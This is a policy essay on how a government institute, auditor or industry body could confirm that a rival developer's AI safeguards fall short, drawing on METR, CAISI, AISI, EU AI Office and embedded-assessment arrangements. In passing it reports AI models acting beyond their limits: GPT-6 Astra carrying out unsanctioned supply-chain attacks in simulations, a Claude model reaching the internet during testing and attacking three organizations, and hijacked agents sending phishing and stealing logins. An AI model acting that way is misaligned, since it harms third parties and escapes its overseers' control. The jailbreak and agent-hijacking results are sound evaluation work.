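The body would need B's records to judge how well B monitors accounts and secures its model weights. Logs could show how many suspicious accounts B's monitors flagged last month and how long staff took to close them, and access records could show who can copy the weights. Interviews could establish whether people follow the procedures and whether the files omit anything important. Interviews are weaker evidence for numbers, since METR has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. Watching the systems at work also helps. METR's *Updates* list weaknesses that testers found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring of their own AI agents by spending weeks inside the companies.

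Records also cover models that B hasn't released, and OpenAI's clause may cover these too. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that, apart from one jump, its rate of progress had barely changed. Its public models alone could support that view, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Those scores come from the deepest outside look at a developer so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though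 a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on material it had to leave out, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. A similar check at B might help a confirming body judge how seriously B takes its safeguards, but B could also call it off.

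On 4 December 2026, Anthropic declined to give the full version to a committee of the British Parliament. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers", and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so it does not seem to have been hiding a result it disliked.

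The same reason for secrecy would be stronger in a confirmation case, because the developer asking for the finding is itself one of those "other AI developers". A would have to take the body's word for much of what it saw at B, and would have trouble supporting a claim to be the more protective of the two. The companies can't easily solve this by exchanging information directly. Cotra writes that sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult, so companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish.

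Access to records doesn't rule out deception either. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and place the best current practice at the first. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. B has a good deal to lose from an unfavorable finding, so it may have more reason to deceive auditors than a developer that invited an audit.

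### Why would the rival agree?

Unless a government can compel access, the body gets the last three kinds only with B's consent, which B has little reason to give under a clause like OpenAI's. If B cooperates and the body finds B's safeguards inadequate, A may relax its own, and B will have helped a competitor cut costs while damaging its own reputation. A must keep its safeguards if the body finds B's comparable, but also if B refuses and the body can't reach a finding. Refusing is therefore safer for B whatever its safeguards are like, apart from any reputation it might earn by passing.

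A rival's incentive to let inspectors in changes under Anthropic's appendix. A rival with excellent safeguards would have a reason to admit them if it wanted to hold Anthropic to its promise to match well-protected competitors, but a careless rival would have no such reason.

When a developer does consent, it usually sets terms. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One requires them to keep what they learn confidential, use it only for their work for OpenAI, and get written approval before they publish. If B used the same terms, a tester that had found serious weaknesses in B's unreleased model could not use that knowledge to help confirm A's claim. Another excerpt exempts results from versions OpenAI has already made public, and lets other information be disclosed after two years, except for trade secrets. Both exceptions would help a confirming body, although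 two years is too long to wait. Testers may not even be able to admit they know something. According to METR (2026), its staff restrict the most sensitive information about unreleased models, including which developer they are working with, to the researchers involved.

Companies have sometimes used these rights sparingly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and they changed no conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their work. METR also did not change its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI read the draft. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

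The need for consent can also affect what evaluators are willing to say. In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission. The companies had no right to approve the published report, but any of them could withdraw silently before agreeing to let METR use its information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's dependence on good relations with companies influenced its decisions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A confirming body could not avoid such comparisons, because it would have to say whether B's safeguards are comparable to A's.

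### Should refusal count against the rival?

B can defeat most claims about its monitoring by keeping its records closed if refusal never counts as evidence. But if refusal counts as proof, A can ask for more than any sensible company would hand over and then use the refusal against B. A company may have honest reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or doubting that the body can keep its data safe. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it counts both incidents as near-misses and has since invested more in security.

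A developer's refusal to show its monitoring records is stronger evidence of inadequate safeguards if well-protected developers would rarely refuse. Suppose the body initially puts the chance that B's safeguards are inadequate at 50%, and believes that 90% of badly protected developers would refuse and 40% of well-protected ones would. A refusal then raises the chance to 69%. If only 10% of well-protected developers would refuse, it raises the chance to 90%.

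The body can change those percentages by asking for less material and protecting it better. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. At B, the body might ask only for a random sample of last month's account closures with customers' names removed, which few well-protected developers would have a good reason to refuse.

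Before giving any weight to B's refusal to share its monitoring records, the body should check whether it needs them. It could assume that B's monitoring works as well as B says, and then compare B's safeguards with A's. B might still fall short, for example if attackers can get past its model's refusals within minutes and need only one answer, and then the missing records make no difference. If B would pass on that assumption, the finding depends on records that only B can show, and refusing to show a small, well-protected sample should count against B on monitoring. That refusal should not count as evidence that B's model has crossed the capability threshold, which the body would still have to establish by testing the model.

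## Could a government AI institute make the finding?

Unlike other outsiders, a government can pass a law that forces a rival developer to open its closed records. The European Union has such a law, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces it. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI need a developer's agreement to look closely at a closed model.

| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
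|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A reorganization by the Commerce Secretary | A research body inside a government department | The EU's AI Act |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary | The Commission can demand it |
| Penalties it can bring | None | None | Fines and limits on sale |
| Who controls its leadership | The Commerce Secretary | The science department and its ministers | The Commission |
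| Published findings on named models | Several, mainly on Chinese models | Many, mainly on American models | Apparently none yet under its new powers |

### CAISI's place in the US government

CAISI began with an announcement rather than a law. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that, at President Trump's direction, he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Another secretary could reshape it just as easily. It stayed inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported in September 2026 that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By November CAISI, which had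 judged DeepSeek and Kimi under its old name, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a closed model. In 2026 Trump issued an order that asks developers to show the government their most powerful models before launch, with a 30-day window for review. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finalized its testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but still hadn't released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So outsiders can't tell whether the government may publish the problems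 it finds in a model that a company has shared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. If a developer relaxed its safeguards because of a finding made under unpublished rules, the public would have to take that finding on similar faith.

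CAISI's directors haven't lasted long. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then gave the job to Chris Fall instead. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department reversed its decision. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Lutnick that the department ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many believed the reason was the administration's hostility toward his former employer, presumably Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director took over as acting head. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

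This would give the losing side in a confirmation case an easy reason to reject the finding, especially if Anthropic were one of the parties, though it doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. Burns might have had the opposite problem, since he had worked for both companies whose frameworks depend on what rivals do.

### CAISI's findings on Chinese models

The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. On 30 September 2025 it released a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two results on safeguards:

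- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American reference models responded to 8%.
- CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

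A confirming body would need numbers like these, because they compare both sides' refusals under the same attack. They cover only part of what a developer does to prevent misuse, though, and the attack was a common one. A skilled attacker might have narrowed the gap by finding an attack that worked better on the American models.

The evaluation can also be criticized because a national agency was assessing its own country's competitors. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, so the agency has a declared interest in the result. Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. CAISI also measured things that have little to do with severe harm, such as the cost of running the models and how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which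 DeepSeek's models did four times as often as the American ones.

The criticism is stronger against the choice of subjects and Lutnick's presentation of the results than against the measurements. When CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4, it ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It then reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, to check that a faulty setup wasn't lowering the model's performance. An agency that only wanted a bad result would have had little reason to do this.

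CAISI has also published findings partly favorable to Chinese developers. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. When it evaluated the safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, CAISI found that the model assisted with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models. But the model appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

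National bias could push a finding on a relaxation trigger either way, because the trigger requires a rival's model to be both dangerous and badly protected. Officials who want to show that Chinese models are unsafe would lean toward confirming, as would officials who want to free an American company from costly safeguards. But officials who want to show that China is far behind would lean toward placing its models below the capability threshold, which would defeat the claim. Lutnick said in one statement both that DeepSeek's models were unsafe and that they lagged American ones. If Developer A had relied on the DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, it would have had good evidence of weak refusals, but also an official statement that the model trailed "far behind".

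CAISI's most recent evaluation of a Kimi model was in July 2026, when it tested K3 jointly with UK AISI. In one test, the institutes measured how far a model could get toward exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed the institutes' entire simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

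The institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on the V8 test alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they had nothing to compare K3's weak safeguards with. A developer that wanted to invoke OpenAI's clause would need a second round of tests with every model's safeguards on.

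### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is a research organization within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Britain set it up in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems over the next two years. It isn't a regulator. If a company declines to share an unreleased model, AISI can test whatever is publicly available. Its staff answer to the department, and ministers could change its priorities or leadership.

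AISI does publish results for named models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated network attack later used on K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the models to find, and it followed many of the practices that real defenders use.

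AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulations. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

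OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which OpenAI had already concluded Astra could do. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is fairly good evidence of the second ability but weaker evidence of the first, since it was one simulated network. AISI disclosed in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that a setup error had given the models extra starting access, and no defenders were fighting back. "Support" is therefore about the right word for what AISI found.

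AISI confirmed OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, which OpenAI had announced at launch, so OpenAI had little reason to dispute the result. AISI had tested a pre-release version in November with the cyber safeguards off. A rival facing the same finding after a competitor's complaint would have good reason to dispute the test and withhold the version without safeguards. AISI's result also doesn't show whether Astra's safeguards are adequate, because the test measured only what the model could do without them.

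The test could still be useful in a case about a rival. AISI expects to test frontier models from other laboratories. If it ran Developer B's model on Zero Energy and the model succeeded in every run, B's model would have matched Astra, which OpenAI calls Critical. That result would give OpenAI's threshold a public point of comparison, and OpenAI could hardly hold the two models to different standards.

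AISI also has some of the experience it would need to judge safeguards. The UK government, describing the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, wrote that every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied across companies. AISI's testers record how long they need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way of getting past a model's safeguards. This is close to the measure of attacker effort needed to compare A with B. However, AISI also works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, so if it had advised B on its filters, it would partly be judging its own advice.

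AISI depends on voluntary access, but it has still published unfavourable findings about a developer. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models did. Six weeks later AISI was testing the pre-release version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI evidently did not withdraw its access in response. But a finding that let Anthropic or Google drop an expensive safeguard would hurt OpenAI more than that report did, because it would also help a competitor.

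A reluctant rival could also cite concerns about AISI's own security. The institute has published an incident report about unsanctioned behavior by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests, and on 1 October it described security improvements to its testing environment and the work that remains. AISI deserves credit for this openness, but the disclosures also give a company a legitimate reason to hesitate before handing over a version of its model with the safeguards removed.

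### The EU's AI Office and its scientific panel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gets its powers from the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly those large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, and if those don't show whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate a systemic risk directly. The Commission can request access to the model for an evaluation through an API or other technical means, including source code.

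If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Developer B could no longer safely keep its records closed.

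A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The Commission selects them, but they must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take instructions from nobody. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

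Developer A could send the panel its evidence about B, but A would have no right to a decision. The Act gives a right to complain to companies that build their own products on a model, and A would be complaining as a competitor. A qualified alert would not be enough either, because it would state a suspicion about risk, while OpenAI's clause requires a finding that B's safeguards fall short of OpenAI's.

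The Commission's own decisions would have the same limitation, because the Commission would judge B against the duties in the AI Act, not against Developer A's threshold or safeguards. B could satisfy the Act and still be less careful than A, or break one of the Act's documentation rules while protecting its model well. The Commission must also keep trade secrets confidential, so A might still lack the details it needed to compare itself with B. The underlying test results would be most useful to a confirming body, if the Commission could publish them.

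The new powers are already being tested in a different kind of case, over OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and a similar incident at Anthropic. In the Anthropic incident, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

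The Commission's lawyers may have difficulty because the Act exempts research activities. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But both incidents happened during tests, and Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers contest the Act's reach. This matters for confirmation because OpenAI's clause covers systems a rival has developed as well as those it has released. If the exemption protects internal testing, the Commission may be unable to demand access to a model that B has built but not yet put on the market. It would also have little power over a rival that offers nothing in the EU.

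The AI Office has less independence than its scientific panel. Commission officials run it, and the commissioners above them decide on fines. EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives some protection against pressure from a country whose company could be affected. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, but that is far too drastic a response to one bad finding. A company can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice of the EU, so B could at least have a court review a decision to fine it.

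### What governments would bring to the decision

No government is neutral toward every developer. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. Britain has no company of its own on the scale of OpenAI, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The EU has Mistral, a French developer, and the two companies it is preparing to investigate are American. A sensible rule would disqualify an institute when its government has an obvious stake in one side. That rule might let CAISI judge a dispute between two American companies, but it would exclude CAISI from a dispute with a Chinese company, where a US developer would most want its help.

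The bigger problem for CAISI and AISI is that they rely on companies' goodwill. If companies stopped sharing models because the results might help their competitors, the government would lose the early warning that the tests now provide, which is probably worth more to the public than a confirmation service for developers. An institute could reduce this risk by judging a rival's system only from public versions and published weights, but it would then know little about the rival's monitoring. The Commission faces less of this trade-off because it can demand what it needs.

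The public does have some influence over a government body. Khanna could write to Lutnick about CAISI's leadership, and he also complained that the center had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. That complaint shows how a government can steer an institute without changing any results, by deciding which subjects it reports on. A confirming body would therefore need a duty to publish its answer in every case it accepts, including when it finds nothing wrong.

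Government intelligence agencies may also have secret evidence that a criminal group has started using B's model, or that a foreign state has stolen its weights. This evidence would be most useful for supporting the claim that B's release raised the risk to the world. But neither B nor the public could check it, and ministers who wanted a particular answer could use the secrecy to hide a weak case. The institute could reduce that danger by using secret evidence only for the claim about risk, and relying on publishable tests for its findings about capability and safeguards.

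### When two governments' institutes disagree

Some apparent disagreements between institutes would arise because they measured different things. CAISI estimates that China's best models are roughly eight months behind America's across many skills. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tests, down from six to ten months in 2025. Both estimates can be right, but someone who wanted to know how far behind B was could quote either one.

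Some disagreements between the institutes would be real. For example, CAISI might find that B's model crosses the capability threshold while AISI finds that it doesn't, because B gave only one of them a version without safeguards. If Developer A may rely on either institute, it will choose the one that agrees with it. Suppose each institute confirms 10% of unfounded claims and 80% of actual violations, and their errors are independent. Accepting either finding would confirm 19% of the unfounded claims and 96% of the violations. Requiring both would confirm 1% of the unfounded claims and 64% of the violations. Institutes that share their tests, as AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3, would tend to make the same mistakes, so a second finding would help less than in this example.

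Developer A's framework should therefore name the institutes whose findings count before any dispute begins. If the institutes disagree, A should keep its safeguards while they compare evidence on the specific claim they dispute and, if they can, run a joint test. The institute with better access to B should usually carry more weight on that claim, whichever way it ruled.

A dispute between the United States and China would be much harder to settle this way. Suppose Moonshot adopted a clause like OpenAI's, and a Chinese government institute found that an American model was inadequately safeguarded. American officials would probably dismiss the finding as self-serving, and Chinese officials could dismiss a CAISI finding against Moonshot for the same reason. Each developer could then relax its safeguards with its own government's approval, which would give the other side new evidence that those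 safeguards were inadequate.

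## Could auditors or an industry body make the finding?

A private auditor could avoid part of this problem, because it answers to no government and could work for developers in several countries. But only a few companies build frontier models, so an auditor that rules against one of them may lose a large share of its future work.

### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described how a profession of such auditors might work. Independent experts would check a developer's safety and security claims against its private records, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The group includes people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI models, so it knows the work well but also stands to benefit if there is more of it.

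Only the lower two of the proposal's four AI Assurance Levels are achievable for now. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor gets more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. An auditor would probably need that level to confirm that a closed model is badly protected, because account monitoring and weight security depend on how the whole company works.

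Current assessments fall short partly because of their contracts. Developers usually negotiate separate terms with each assessor, and the public rarely sees those terms. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. The conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, since developers keep changing their models and filters. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

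A confirmation would need such an expiry rule. If Developer B repaired its filters a month after an auditor found them inadequate, Developer A might have to restore some of the safeguards it had removed, because a clause like OpenAI's requires A to remain more protective than B. Someone would have to keep checking B to know when the finding no longer held.

The proposal doesn't cover the comparison with A's safeguards, so A would have to ask for that separately.

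### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work on site. According to the announcement, they may receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

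| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
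| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, as a pilot for a fuller assessment in 2027 |

OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so even a very successful pilot would leave most of a confirming body's questions about misuse and theft unanswered.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly.

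Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the committee will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, forbid OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

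OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and *cooling-off periods*, which generally make people wait before they move between a company and its auditor. The protocols include responsible disclosure periods too, which normally give a company time to repair a weakness before the public learns of it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked for such time in September.

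Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors in the program have very narrow access and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

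In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The dispute is unresolved, but one of the protections worked. The public knows about the disagreement because Apollo had kept the right to talk about it.

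### An audit at a competitor's request

If Developer A asked one of these organizations to rule on Developer B, the organization could use the on-site environment only if B provided it. If the organization were already auditing inside B, the usual confidentiality terms would prevent it from using what it had learned there.

Disputes over redactions would need a different judge. At OpenAI, a committee of the company's own board ultimately decides an assessor's objection to a redaction. That is reasonable when both sides want the assessment to succeed, but in a case against B, B's directors would be deciding whether the public may read evidence that B is careless and that a competitor may cut its own costs. An arbitrator whom both companies had accepted in advance would be a better judge. B should still be able to object to an individual auditor on grounds of security or conflict of interest,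 but A needs the same right, and neither should choose the team.

Conflict disclosures would have to cover twice as many relationships, because an evaluator could have ties to both the company under assessment and its competitor. Transluce plans to document its conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that AEF-1 forbids the company under assessment to control the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to do so. An evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding in it, but the shareholding alone doesn't disqualify the evaluator.

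Goodfire, for example, received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. The public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the assessment looks a lot like contract work. These ties may do little harm in a project that mainly helps OpenAI's researchers, but if Anthropic wanted a finding against OpenAI, either company could reasonably object to Goodfire.

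Auditors could adapt a rule from medicine. Bak-Coleman cites a policy of two American heart associations under which a panel member's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that competes with the one under discussion. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an auditor with such a tie to A could explain a test to the team but have no say in the verdict on B.

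Cooling-off periods would be harder to extend. AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the recorded answer was still "No". METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, so the problem is that the question is too narrow. Bak-Coleman contrasts it with the policy of the journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

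A four-year exclusion would remove many of the people who know how the safeguards work, since it would cover everyone who had worked for any frontier developer since late 2022. A better rule would require people to disclose any such work from the past four years, exclude only those who did it more recently, perhaps within the past year, and ban all job talks with either company during the case.

A ban on redacting unfavorable results would be more valuable than it is now, because B would have more to hide. But if B could block all results about internal models, the auditor couldn't confirm that B had developed a dangerous system without releasing it, a case OpenAI's clause also covers.

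If a responsible disclosure period gives B, say, 60 days to repair its monitoring before the auditor publishes, B may repair it, and A would then no longer have grounds to relax its own safeguards. A would be annoyed at having carried the burden of stronger safeguards in the meantime, but this is the best result available for everyone else, since B's safeguards improve and A's stay in place. An auditor should therefore give B a short, fixed time to make repairs, then test the repaired system before ruling.

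A developer could avoid some of the hostility by agreeing to regular audits before anyone accuses it. METR designed its early 2026 assessment of four rival developers to be repeated periodically rather than tied to launches. If all the developers also agreed in advance that the auditor could use such a review to answer a confirmation request, B would find it harder to withdraw only when A complained. METR's current arrangement falls well short of this, because each company approves what METR may disclose.

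### Who should pay the auditor?

Most auditors in other industries are paid by the company they audit, which gives them a reason to please it. A confirmation case involves two companies, and payment could bias the finding toward either one.

| Who pays | The error to expect | A further difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The accused (B) | Missed violations | B can pick a lenient auditor |
| The accuser (A) | False alarms | B has little reason to trust the auditor or open its records |
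| A common fund | Depends on who controls the fund | Developers could cut off an auditor that is too strict |
| The state | Depends on the government's interest in the companies | Ministers can reduce the budget |

The Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on this. It required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did.

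The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors according to their accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

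This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are hired and paid. It doesn't isolate the effect of who pays them, because the researchers also changed how auditors were assigned and checked. The researchers also didn't test payment by an accuser. Still, the Gujarat auditors erred in favor of whoever hired them, so an auditor hired by A would probably tend to favor A.

Some of the method would transfer easily. A second team could repeat an attack on B's public model in a few days, as the checkers in Gujarat repeated a smoke measurement. Repeating an inspection of B's monitoring would take much more work, and two competent teams could disagree about the result even if both were honest. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If six organizations can do the work, but two have ties to A and two others to B, only two remain, and B will know in advance which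 auditors to treat well.

A common fund with random assignment is probably the best of the four options. All frontier developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and a board without developers on it could manage the money. The auditor should receive the same fee whether or not it confirms the trigger. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US-listed companies. The new body could withdraw accreditation from an auditor whose findings repeatedly failed a second check.

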